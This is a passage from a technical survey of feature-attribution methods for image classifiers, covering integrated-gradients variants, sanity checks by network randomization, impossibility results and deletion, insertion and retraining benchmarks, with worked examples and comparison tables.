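The simplest repair is to stop early. Split IG, by Miglani and colleagues, keeps only the part of the path before the score has made 90% of its total change. The attributions therefore add up to 90% of that change, and the user has to choose the threshold. On Inception-v3, the gap between deleting the lowest-ranked and the highest-ranked pixels grew from 0.249 to 0.284, and the maps became less sensitive to changes in the image. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) also concentrates on the part of the path where the logit changes quickly.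 In one of its examples, the gradient 2% of the way along the path was an excellent explanation by itself.

Kamalov and colleagues do nearly the reverse by drawing baselines at random along the path. With uniform sampling, this weights each gradient by its position α, so gradients at the saturated end count most. They prove that this cuts the variance from gradient noise by two thirds. For a linear model, however, the same weights halve the attributions, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the signal.

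### Averaging the noise away

SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, leaves the path alone and averages the maps of n noisy copies of the photograph:

SG(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + ε_k).

M can be any gradient-based map, including integrated gradients, and each ε_k is a new sample of random noise. Averaging tends to cancel gradients that fluctuate when the pixels change slightly, leaving those that stay consistent. According to the review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), SmoothGrad's developers got sharper maps when the standard deviation of the noise was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values.

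That much noise pushes some pixel values out of range. A pure white pixel, for example, ends up brighter than white in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the remaining noise to these out-of-range images and estimates its share at up to 12.6%.

SmoothGrad is closely related to GradientSHAP. Sturmfels and colleagues show that expected gradients with Gaussian baselines has almost the same formula as SmoothGrad multiplied by the input, but expected gradients multiplies by the noise alone and samples the whole path. They suggest that the maps look smooth because independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the network can't rely on just one pixel of a group.

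Smoothed integrated gradients still satisfies linearity and assigns 0 to pixels that the model ignores. Like GradientSHAP with its noise option, it does not satisfy completeness for the original photograph.

### Sharpening instead of fading in

Blur IG, from Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, starts with a heavily blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it. If L_i is pixel i's value at blur level α, its attribution is

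∫ ∂f(L)/∂L_i · ∂L_i/∂α dα,

taken from the strongest blur down to none. The second factor is the rate at which the pixel changes, which depends on how much it differs from its surroundings at that level. Credit therefore goes first to broad shapes and then to fine texture. A black patch on a whale changes as the blur lifts, so it doesn't automatically get 0.

The order in which credit accumulates can show the scale of detail a network relies on. As the blur decreased, an Inception-ResNet network gained most of its evidence for "steel arch bridge" when the blur was between 6 and 3 pixels wide, and most of its evidence for "Maltese dog" below 3 pixels, presumably because dog breeds differ in fine detail.

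Xu and colleagues chose blur because it doesn't strengthen existing bright or dark spots, whereas fading in from random noise can add shapes that aren't in the photograph. In one comparison, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM highlighted the top of an eggnog container, while Blur IG highlighted the printed label. The network classified similar containers without a label as "water jug", which supports Blur IG's result.

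Blur IG is a path method, so it satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy. It does not satisfy symmetry, because two equally bright pixels that the model treats alike can have different neighbours, so their values can change differently as the blur is removed. Xu and colleagues argue that symmetry makes little sense for inputs with a geometry. A pixel can also brighten and then darken as the blur is removed, and this reversal can give its attribution the wrong sign.

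Blur IG still requires the user to choose a maximum blur, although "Attribution in Scale and Space" says that the method eliminates the baseline. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the original image and its output for the most blurred image, which may retain some evidence for the class.

### Letting the network steer

Guided IG keeps the baseline but changes the path from it to the photograph. At each step, it takes the pixels that haven't yet reached their final values and moves only those with the smallest absolute gradients, by default the lowest 10%, towards the photograph. It moves pixels with large gradients later, when their gradients may have shrunk.

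The order can matter a great deal when evidence is redundant. Make one eye in the three-region classifier slightly weaker:

f = min(1, x1 + 0.9·x2) + 0.2·x3.

Integrated gradients attributes 0.53 to the stronger eye and 0.47 to the weaker one. Guided IG, moving one region at a time, starts with the background, which gets 0.2. It then moves the weaker eye, which gets 0.9 because the cap has not yet been reached. The stronger eye moves last and gets only the 0.1 left under the cap. The weaker eye therefore gets nine times the attribution of the stronger one, even though the model is slightly less sensitive to it.

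Anchors limit such detours by forcing the path to return to the straight line at fixed points. With one anchor halfway, the eyes get 0.5 each. The paper tested up to 40 anchors. The table shows its scores for how well each method ranks annotated pixels above the rest. Methods that need a baseline use a black one.

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
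| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.637 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors, with SmoothGrad | 0.795 | 0.645 |

Without anchors, Guided IG did better than integrated gradients on everyday photographs but worse than an edge detector on retinal images. SmoothGrad showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that sparser maps suit retinal images, where averaging can blur small signs of disease. In Geiger and colleagues' medical tests, Guided IG placed the same share of attribution outside the diseased region as plain integrated gradients with a black baseline, to two decimal places, on all three datasets. *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024), which uses gradients to build both the path and a counterfactual baseline, did worse than either method in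 those tests.

Another experiment, which doesn't use human outlines, computes attributions along paths that run from a photograph through random points and back to the same photograph. Following any such loop in reverse cancels its attributions, so each pixel's average attribution should be 0. Guided IG's squared error was between a fifth and just over a quarter of that of integrated gradients.

Guided IG keeps completeness and implementation invariance, but not always linearity. It also can't compute the steps for one image in parallel, because each step depends on the one before. The user still has to choose a baseline, and now also the number of anchors.

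### Doing without a baseline image

Two methods from 2026 change both the baseline and the path between it and the photograph. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines "no information" as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method alters the photograph in small steps until the prediction is nearly uniform, then adds up the gradients along the way. To plan the steps, it takes the square roots of the class probabilities, which places each prediction on a sphere, and follows the shortest arc to the uniform prediction.

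One test on Inception-v3 restored pixels to a blurred image in order of attribution. The average score was 0.71 for FRInGe, 0.65 for integrated gradients and 0.76 for Blur IG, which may have benefited from the test's use of blur. On a version that also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence, FRInGe had the highest average on five of six networks, compared with ten other methods. FRInGe was less stable than integrated gradients under small changes to the image on four of the six networks.

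FRInGe searches for a baseline image, so the user doesn't have to pick one, but any pixel the search never changes gets an attribution of 0. The resulting baseline depends on limits on the step size and a preference for smooth changes, which Martino and Tschiatschek tuned for each network. The search can also stop before the prediction is uniform, and the attributions then account for the difference from the point where it stopped.

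Reveal-IG, the method in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, replaces each image on the path with a set of random images and follows their average score. Each pixel value starts as random noise around the average colour, and the noise then narrows around the photograph's own values. A pixel that has the average colour can still receive attribution, because its uncertainty shrinks even though its mean doesn't move. Averaging also weakens what the paper calls shadows, where a bump in the score on the straight path changes the attributions of an input far from the bump.

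The paper's comparison of the methods used ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50. The first two columns give the average score when restoring pixels in order of attribution minus the average when removing them in that order. The first column ranks pixels by positive evidence only, and the second ranks them by absolute value. SmoothGrad here smooths the plain gradient.

| Method | Positive evidence | Size only | Share of positive attribution on the object |
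|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.52 |
| Expected gradients | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.020 | 0.165 | 0.57 |
| Guided IG | 0.104 | 0.133 | 0.58 |
| Blur IG | 0.085 | 0.199 | 0.57 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.60 |

Reveal-IG mainly improves the signs of the attributions, separating evidence for the class from evidence against it much better than the other methods do. Its attributions still agree only weakly with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.02 for integrated gradients.

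Reveal-IG takes about 1.1 seconds per image, seven times as long as integrated gradients. Its distribution of noisy images never narrows completely to the original photograph, so the attributions add up to a change in the average score of slightly noisy photographs rather than to the score of the photograph itself. The noise is also independent for each pixel, which makes the images early in the path as unnatural as faded copies of the photograph. The paper acknowledges that Reveal-IG shifts the main choice from a baseline to a family of distributions and a path through them.

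## Do the maps depend on what the model has learned?

An edge detector can draw a convincing outline of an object without running the classifier, so a sensible-looking map may reflect the photograph more than the network. One way to check is to erase what the network has learned and compute the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't explain what the network learned in training.

### Scrambling the network

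Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output down, and computed a new map after each step until all the weights were random. They also randomized individual layers while leaving the rest intact. They ran this test on Inception v3 and on smaller networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

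In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the pictures, so the network can only guess on new images. A map that explains how images relate to their true labels should look very different for this network than for one trained normally.

They compared maps in four ways:

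- Spearman's rank correlation between the signed attributions.
- The same correlation after dropping the signs.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two maps patch by patch.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarize the directions of the edges in each map.

The plain gradient's maps changed substantially, so the method passed the test. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at every ReLU, hardly changed even when all the weights were random.

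For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The rank correlation of absolute values and the two measures of visual structure reflected this similarity, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. In the networks trained on shuffled labels, many attributions also changed sign while the digit remained recognizable, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

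### Why the outline survives

With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the photograph. Random weights scramble the gradient but don't change the photograph, so the product is a noisy copy of the photograph.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with values 1 and 0.1, the baseline is black, and the network is linear with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each attribution is the pixel's value times its weight. The bright pixel gets the larger absolute attribution in about 94% of such networks, even though none of them has learned anything. Its attribution is positive in half of the networks and negative in the rest. A map of absolute values would therefore nearly always highlight the bright pixel, while a signed map would change at random from network to network.

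In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues also found that multiplying by the input makes the input's structure appear in the map, regardless of the model's parameters. They add that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

The network's architecture also affects the maps. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a single convolutional layer with one small filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform region, the same ReLUs are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant, and it changes only where the image does. Even the plain gradient of this untrained network therefore traces edges.

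### Signed and absolute maps

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the developers of integrated gradients, disputed an earlier version of this work. They repeated the weight test on MNIST and found that the result depended on how they compared the maps.

| Comparison of the trained and randomized networks' maps | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that aren't black | About 0.4 |
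| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |

The first figure is mostly an artefact of black pixels. They make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image, and with a black baseline they get an attribution of exactly 0 from any network. In absolute maps, these zeros tie for the lowest rank in both maps. If 80% of the pixels are zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated, the rank correlation is still about 0.98. In signed maps, the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking, with unrelated values above and below them, and the correlation disappears. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which ran a randomization test on a weather model, avoided Spearman's correlation for a similar reason.

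The second figure comes from multiplying by the input. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by random vectors, the absolute values of the products had an average correlation of 0.42, so integrated gradients could hardly score lower on this measure.

Both results are correct. The signed correlation shows that the attribution values depend on what the network has learned. The absolute correlation is closer to what people see, because many programs draw attributions without their signs, and a viewer could easily miss that the network is random. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative attributions separately, though they concede that little is known about how viewers interpret the difference. Another sign of a random network is the total of the attributions, which approached 0 as they randomized the network because the score for the original label fell. Drawing programs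 usually hide this total by rescaling each map.

### Is the test fair?

A map can also stay the same because it was correct for both the trained and the random network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network that responds to the image at all will respond to the digit, and a trained network should too, so we learn little about the method when their maps are similar. Many ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they show one centred object.

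They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a part of the image that a random one wouldn't be expected to favor. In one, the network classified whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from a fixed group of classes determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both halves. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld tested only that method and the plain gradient, so their experiments don't show that integrated gradients would also pass. They also worry that a test almost every method can pass is too weak to help people choose between methods.

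In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the test to rank methods, partly because noise scores well. A program that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would get a nearly perfect score, because its maps would not resemble each other. Gradients of deep networks are also noisy, so low similarity between maps may reflect that noise rather than sensitivity to the weights.

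They also object to randomizing from the top down, which leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no random layer above them can. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size, and random weights give the strong group a positive total effect, the weak group's effect exceeds it only about 3% of the time. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of a ResNet-34, its logits still correlated clearly with the old ones, so a faithful map should also stay partly the same.

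Binder and colleagues accept the original principle that changing a model should change its explanation. They would use the test only to check whether randomizing the model changes a method's maps at all, not to choose between two methods whose maps both change.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair these weaknesses in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). They randomized from the bottom up, which destroys the learned features first. To reduce the advantage of noisy methods, they averaged the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before making comparisons. The similarity scores of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad then rose, so part of their earlier success had come from noise. The largest gap between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

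Their second revision doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel at all. It sorts each map's attributions into bins by value and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

ξ = −Σ p_k · ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of pixels in bin k. The score is the relative rise in ξ once every weight is random. If 90% of the pixels were in one bin and 10% in another, and randomization spread them evenly over the two, ξ would rise from 0.33 to 0.69, a score of about 1.1. The idea is that a random network's output is less informative, so its map should be more disordered. An edge detector scores 0, as it should. But the histogram ignores where the pixels are, so a map that moved all its highlights from the bird to the sky could score 0 too.

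Hedström and colleagues applied this score to ten attribution methods, using two ImageNet networks and two networks for small greyscale images. No method was consistently best, and none produced maps as disordered as random attributions, even when the network was fully random.

### Occlusion, LIME and GradientSHAP

Adebayo and colleagues did not test the other three methods, so expectations about them are based mainly on how they work. Occlusion and LIME use only the class scores, so if randomization changes how the scores respond to hidden regions, it must also change the maps.

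The new maps may still resemble the photograph. For a linear model, occlusion scores a patch and LIME scores a superpixel in the same way, by multiplying each pixel's weight by its difference from the fill and adding up the results. A black fill therefore tends to give bright regions scores of larger magnitude, just as a black baseline does. LIME's superpixel boundaries also come from the photograph alone, so even a random selection of superpixels can follow the bird's edge and look convincing.

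Low resolution can also make the maps from before and after randomization look more alike. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes this effect and gives Grad-CAM as an example. Occlusion with large patches may have the same problem.

Like integrated gradients, GradientSHAP multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline. For a random linear network and unlimited draws, each pixel's attribution is its weight times the difference between the pixel's value and its average value in the baselines. If the baselines average to mid-grey, the brightest and darkest parts of the photograph will tend to stand out. With few draws, sampling noise also makes the maps differ, which would look like sensitivity to the weights. A fair test would first compare two runs on the same trained network to measure this noise.

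### Shifting the pixel values

Randomization is a way to test whether a map depends on the model. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether a map stays the same when nothing important has changed. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, giving values from −1 to 0, and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. If w is a neuron's weight vector, b its bias and m the shift, the new bias is b − w·m. This cancels the shift exactly, so both networks give the same score and gradient for every digit.

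The plain gradient gave identical maps. Integrated gradients did so with one baseline and not with another, as a two-pixel example shows. Take

f₁ = 3·x1 − 2·x2 and f₂ = 3·x1 − 2·x2 + 1,

where the second model receives values that are lower by 1. The image has a white pixel followed by a black one.

| Model | Image | Score | Attributions, baseline of zeros | Attributions, black baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
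| f₁, values from 0 to 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| f₂, values from −1 to 0 | (0, −1) | 3 | (0, 2) | (3, 0) |

With a baseline of zeros, all the credit moves from the white pixel in the first model's map to the black pixel in the second's. This happens because zero means black in the first model and white in the second, so the two maps compare the image with different pictures. Using a black baseline for both models gives the same map.

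The black baseline fails when the shift varies across the image. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image, again adjusting the biases to compensate, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. They then calculated a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit, whichever baseline they used.

A natural reply is that the baseline should shift too. If the input and baseline both move by m, their difference and the gradients along the path stay the same, so the map can't change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved a more general version for path methods whose path has a fixed shape. Tan (2022) tested the reply on digits in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*. Shifting the zero baseline restored the map after a uniform shift but, Tan reports, not after a cross-shaped one. The second result contradicts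 the algebra, because the shape of the shift makes no difference if the network compensates exactly, so something else must have differed in that experiment.

The reply resolves the theoretical objection, but users can still mistake the colour a baseline represents. Many image programs subtract an average colour from a photograph before passing it to the network, so a baseline of zeros represents that average colour, even if the user thinks it is black. Users can make the same mistake with a fill of zeros in occlusion or LIME, or with zeros among GradientSHAP's baselines. Describing a baseline or fill by how it looks is safer than describing it by its numerical value.

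### What a complete attribution cannot tell

Even when a map depends on the model and has a sensible baseline, it may not show how changing a pixel would affect the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods, readers cannot safely infer from a positive attribution that increasing the pixel would raise the score, or from a zero attribution that changing it would have no effect.

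The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The method is complete.
- The method is linear, which here means that if a score is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with freely chosen straight-line pieces further away. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this for piecewise linear behaviour.

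It also requires inputs that vary continuously and at least some baseline values outside the neighbourhood in question.

Suppose a single pixel has a value of 0.8 and a baseline of 0, and we want to know how the score changes as the pixel's value varies between 0.7 and 0.9. Each of the four models below is linear between the listed points.

| Model | Score at 0 | At 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | Attribution |
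|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score for 0.8 minus the score for 0. A and B have the same attribution, but brightening the pixel raises A's score and lowers B's. A and C behave identically near the photograph but have different attributions. C and D have attributions of 0 although both respond to the pixel. The same construction works for one pixel at a time in a larger image because of linearity.

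Suppose someone guesses from the attribution whether the score is rising or falling. A and B have the same attribution, so the person must answer "rising" with the same probability p for both. They are then right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. The theorem extends this to any two local behaviours and any rule based on the attribution. The guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

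This is a worst case, and someone who knows more about the model may do better. But errors can be common even in simple families of models. Suppose the score is a·x² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The input is 1, and the baselines have mean 0 and mean square 0.75. The attribution is 0.25a − 1, and the slope at the input is 2a − 1. They have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

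Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction or size of the network's response. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing, but so did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. On tabular data, the last three sometimes did much better. The LIME result is weak evidence about ordinary LIME maps, because this version added slight noise to all the pixels instead of hiding superpixels, and used only 100 noisy copies to fit hundreds or thousands of coefficients.

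The theorem concerns what people can infer from complete attributions, not whether the attributions are correct. In the example, A and B both gain 0.5 between the baseline and the photograph, which is what the attribution measures. Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but it does not show this, and integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity. The theorem also does not cover linear models, whose behaviour most methods recover correctly, or the plain gradient, which reliably describes sufficiently small changes.

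The theorem covers integrated gradients directly. It also covers GradientSHAP without noise, in the limit of unlimited draws, because the paper's definition allows an average over baselines. Occlusion and LIME aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but the example still does. If we treat the pixel as a region and hiding it sets its value to 0, occlusion and LIME's unpenalized fit both give 0.5 for A and for B. Neither method tests the values between 0.7 and 0.9.

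Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model on the changes of interest. Suppose ten pixels contain a watermark, and we want to know whether changing them by 5% can move the score by more than 1%. If the score can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 random trials would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A narrower question needs far fewer runs. We can find out what happens when the watermark turns grey by painting it grey and running the classifier once more, which is a single step of occlusion.

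## Which method is most accurate on images?

No test has settled this, because we have no known correct attributions to compare against. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, if we knew what mattered to a network, we wouldn't need to estimate it. Even knowing the network's exact formula doesn't help. For the three-region classifier, whose formula we know, occlusion gives (0, 0, 0.2) and integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). Both calculations are correct, and the results differ because the methods measure different things.

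Sundararajan and colleagues found no experiment that could tell whether a surprising result came from the attribution map, the model or the altered image used to test them. Suppose a map of a cow photograph highlights the grass. The map may be wrong, or the network may actually rely on grass. We could cover the grass and see whether the cow score falls, but it might also fall because the network wasn't trained on images altered in this way. Each test below rules out some of these explanations, but only by making other assumptions.

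### Removing the top-ranked pixels

Deletion tests replace the parts of an image with a fill, one at a time, starting with the part ranked highest by the attribution map. Insertion tests start with a blank or blurred image and restore the parts in the same order. Both tests average the class score over all the steps. A good map gives a low average for deletion and a high one for insertion.

The three-region classifier, f = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.2·x3, is small enough to test by hand.

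| Order of regions | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, eye, background (integrated gradients, LIME with equal weights) | 1.2, 1.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.65 | 0, 1, 1, 1.2 | 0.80 |
| Background, eye, eye (occlusion) | 1.2, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.80 | 0, 0.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.65 |
| Eye, background, eye | 1.2, 1.2, 1.0, 0 | 0.85 | 0, 1, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.85 |

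The first order beats occlusion's order on both tests, but no order is best on both. The third has the best insertion average and the worst deletion average, because once one eye is visible, the background adds more than the second eye does. The tests also use only the order of the attributions, not their size, so a map that gave the background 0.49 instead of 0.2 would score the same.

The fill color used in a deletion test can also decide which map scores best. The two-pixel killer whale from earlier has the score f = (1 − x1)·x2 and the values (0, 1). Occlusion gives all the credit to the bright pixel with a black fill, and to the dark pixel with a white fill. If deleted pixels are set to black, removing the bright pixel first gives scores of 1, 0 and 0, while removing the dark one first gives 1, 1 and 0, so the black-fill map wins because its score drops sooner. If deleted pixels are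 set to white, the white-fill map wins by the same margin. The ranking of integrated gradients with black and white baselines would reverse in the same way.

A recent comparison shows both problems on real images. In *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026) propose SSI, which divides an image into a grid, measures the effect of replacing each cell, and splits that effect among the cell's colour channels. Added up over the channels, an SSI map is an occlusion map with patches that don't overlap. They tested SSI on a ResNet-18 that identifies bird species and on a network that marks burnt land in satellite images, using the mean colour as the fill. Expected gradients, which is GradientSHAP without noise, appears only in the second test.

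| Method | Birds, deletion (lower is better) | Birds, insertion (higher is better) | Burnt land, deletion | Burnt land, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.009 | 0.713 | 0.155 | 0.664 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.011 | 0.290 | 0.216 | 0.629 |
| Expected gradients | – | – | 0.185 | 0.637 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.018 | 0.348 | 0.210 | 0.550 |
| RISE | 0.018 | 0.689 | 0.289 | 0.613 |

On the birds, integrated gradients scores better than Kernel SHAP and RISE at deletion but worse than both at insertion. This may be partly because the deletion test removes one channel of a cell at a time, while the insertion test restores whole cells. SSI's lead is hard to interpret because the test replaces the same cells with the same fill that SSI used to make its map, so it nearly repeats SSI's own measurements. SSI also led on the satellite images in ROAD, which fills removed pixels from their neighbours,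 so the shared fill may not fully explain its lead. Changing the fill to zeros lowered the insertion score of integrated gradients on the birds from 0.290 to 0.083, so scores from studies with different fills aren't comparable.

### Occlusion against LIME on satellite images

Klotz and colleagues compared occlusion and LIME using ResNets trained on three collections of satellite images, with 1,024 test images from each. Occlusion used a 50-pixel window with a stride of 10, and LIME used 15 superpixels. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the three collections. Higher scores are better in every row.

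| Test | Occlusion | LIME | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the attributions of removed pixels and the drop in score | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Drop in score as the top-ranked segments disappear | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Stability of the map when the image gets slight noise (worst case) | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Share of top-ranked pixels inside the labelled area | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

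Occlusion is clearly ahead on the first test and tied on the second. LIME's maps were less stable than random numbers, probably in part because LIME draws new masks for every run. Grad-CAM, which isn't one of the four methods, did best overall.

Satellite images are a hard case for removal tests because one type of land can fill most of the image. In one scene, the network's confidence in "agricultural land" was still 0.98 after the top-ranked 10% of pixels were removed, and 0.64 after half were removed. Even a good attribution map would score poorly when the top-ranked pixels are removed first, so Klotz and colleagues recommend starting with the least important pixels.

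The study also measured how reliable the tests themselves are. A reliable test should give much the same result after noise that is too weak to change the network's prediction, and a different result after noise that does change it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case stability test scored 0.79, the two removal tests 0.56 and 0.60, and the two tests of overlap with labelled areas about 0.5. The segment test's reliability ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the fill and the order of removal. Of the two removal tests, the one that separates occlusion from LIME more clearly is also the less reliable. A reliable test also isn't necessarily valid. On a second stability test, which measures the average change, random numbers scored better than every real method on two of the three collections.

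### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to deal with unnatural images by retraining the network on them. Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image, such as 90%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
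4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the map found the informative pixels, replacing them should greatly reduce accuracy, even after retraining. With a random 90% of pixels replaced, the original ImageNet network was right 0.5% of the time, and a retrained one was right 63.5% of the time. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to it, not from lost information.

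The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50s retrained on images with the top-ranked 90% of pixels removed. Each figure is an average over several training runs, and lower accuracy indicates a better attribution map.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
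| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Integrated gradients, squared and averaged over noisy copies | 29.4 | 27.8 | 14.9 |

When Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels each method ranked highest, integrated gradients did worse than choosing pixels at random. This is the best-known evidence against the method, but the result depends on how the pixels are ranked. They ranked pixels by signed attribution, so those with strong negative values came last and stayed in the image. When they squared the attributions before ranking, so that only size counted, integrated gradients did slightly better than random.

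The rest of the gap may come more from the pattern of the removed pixels than from their importance. Deleting every second pixel in a checkerboard leaves a legible copy of the image at lower resolution, while deleting the left half removes just as many pixels and may remove the whole object. Integrated gradients removed scattered pixels, while the squared and averaged maps removed entire objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy held up until integrated gradients had removed 70% of the pixels. The paper's own method did better, and smoothing its maps raised its score to the level of the best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports the same bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and ROAD.

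There are three other problems:

- The retrained network is not the one we wanted to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR says more about which features of the dataset are informative than about what a particular model does.
- The holes carry information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can use the positions of missing pixels as cues. If a map removes exactly the pixels of a handwritten 7, the hole is still shaped like a 7.
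- Redundant evidence hides the effect. If we removed one eye from every cat photograph, a new network could learn to use the other eye. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and test several levels of removal, so that a sudden drop can reveal a redundant set.

ROAR also takes an enormous amount of computation for occlusion and LIME, since it needs a map for every training image. ImageNet has about 1.28 million of them, so LIME with its default 1,000 masks would need more than a billion runs of the network before any retraining. Neither method is in the table. *GANMEX* did include occlusion in a version of ROAR that compares pairs of classes. Occlusion scored best there, ahead of expected gradients, when its fills were generated to look like the competing class.

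### Overlap with outlines and with human gaze

We can avoid altering the image by checking whether the attributions fall on the object. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* did this for integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, using 11 networks with 7 million to 303 million parameters. If a hand-drawn outline of the object contains K pixels, the score is the share of the map's top K pixels that lie inside it. A random map's score would be about equal to the share of the image inside the outline. The table gives the range of scores across the networks, excluding runs that didn't converge.

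| Images | Random map | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.30 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.31–0.46 |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.18 | 0.20–0.24 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.20–0.32 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.018–0.032 | 0.016–0.031 | 0.009–0.024 |

The two methods never differed by more than 0.004 for the same network and images, so they were about equally accurate on this test. Both were only slightly better than chance on the cats and dogs, although the networks classified those pictures almost perfectly. The largest network in a family had significantly better maps than the smaller ones in only 11 of 90 comparisons.

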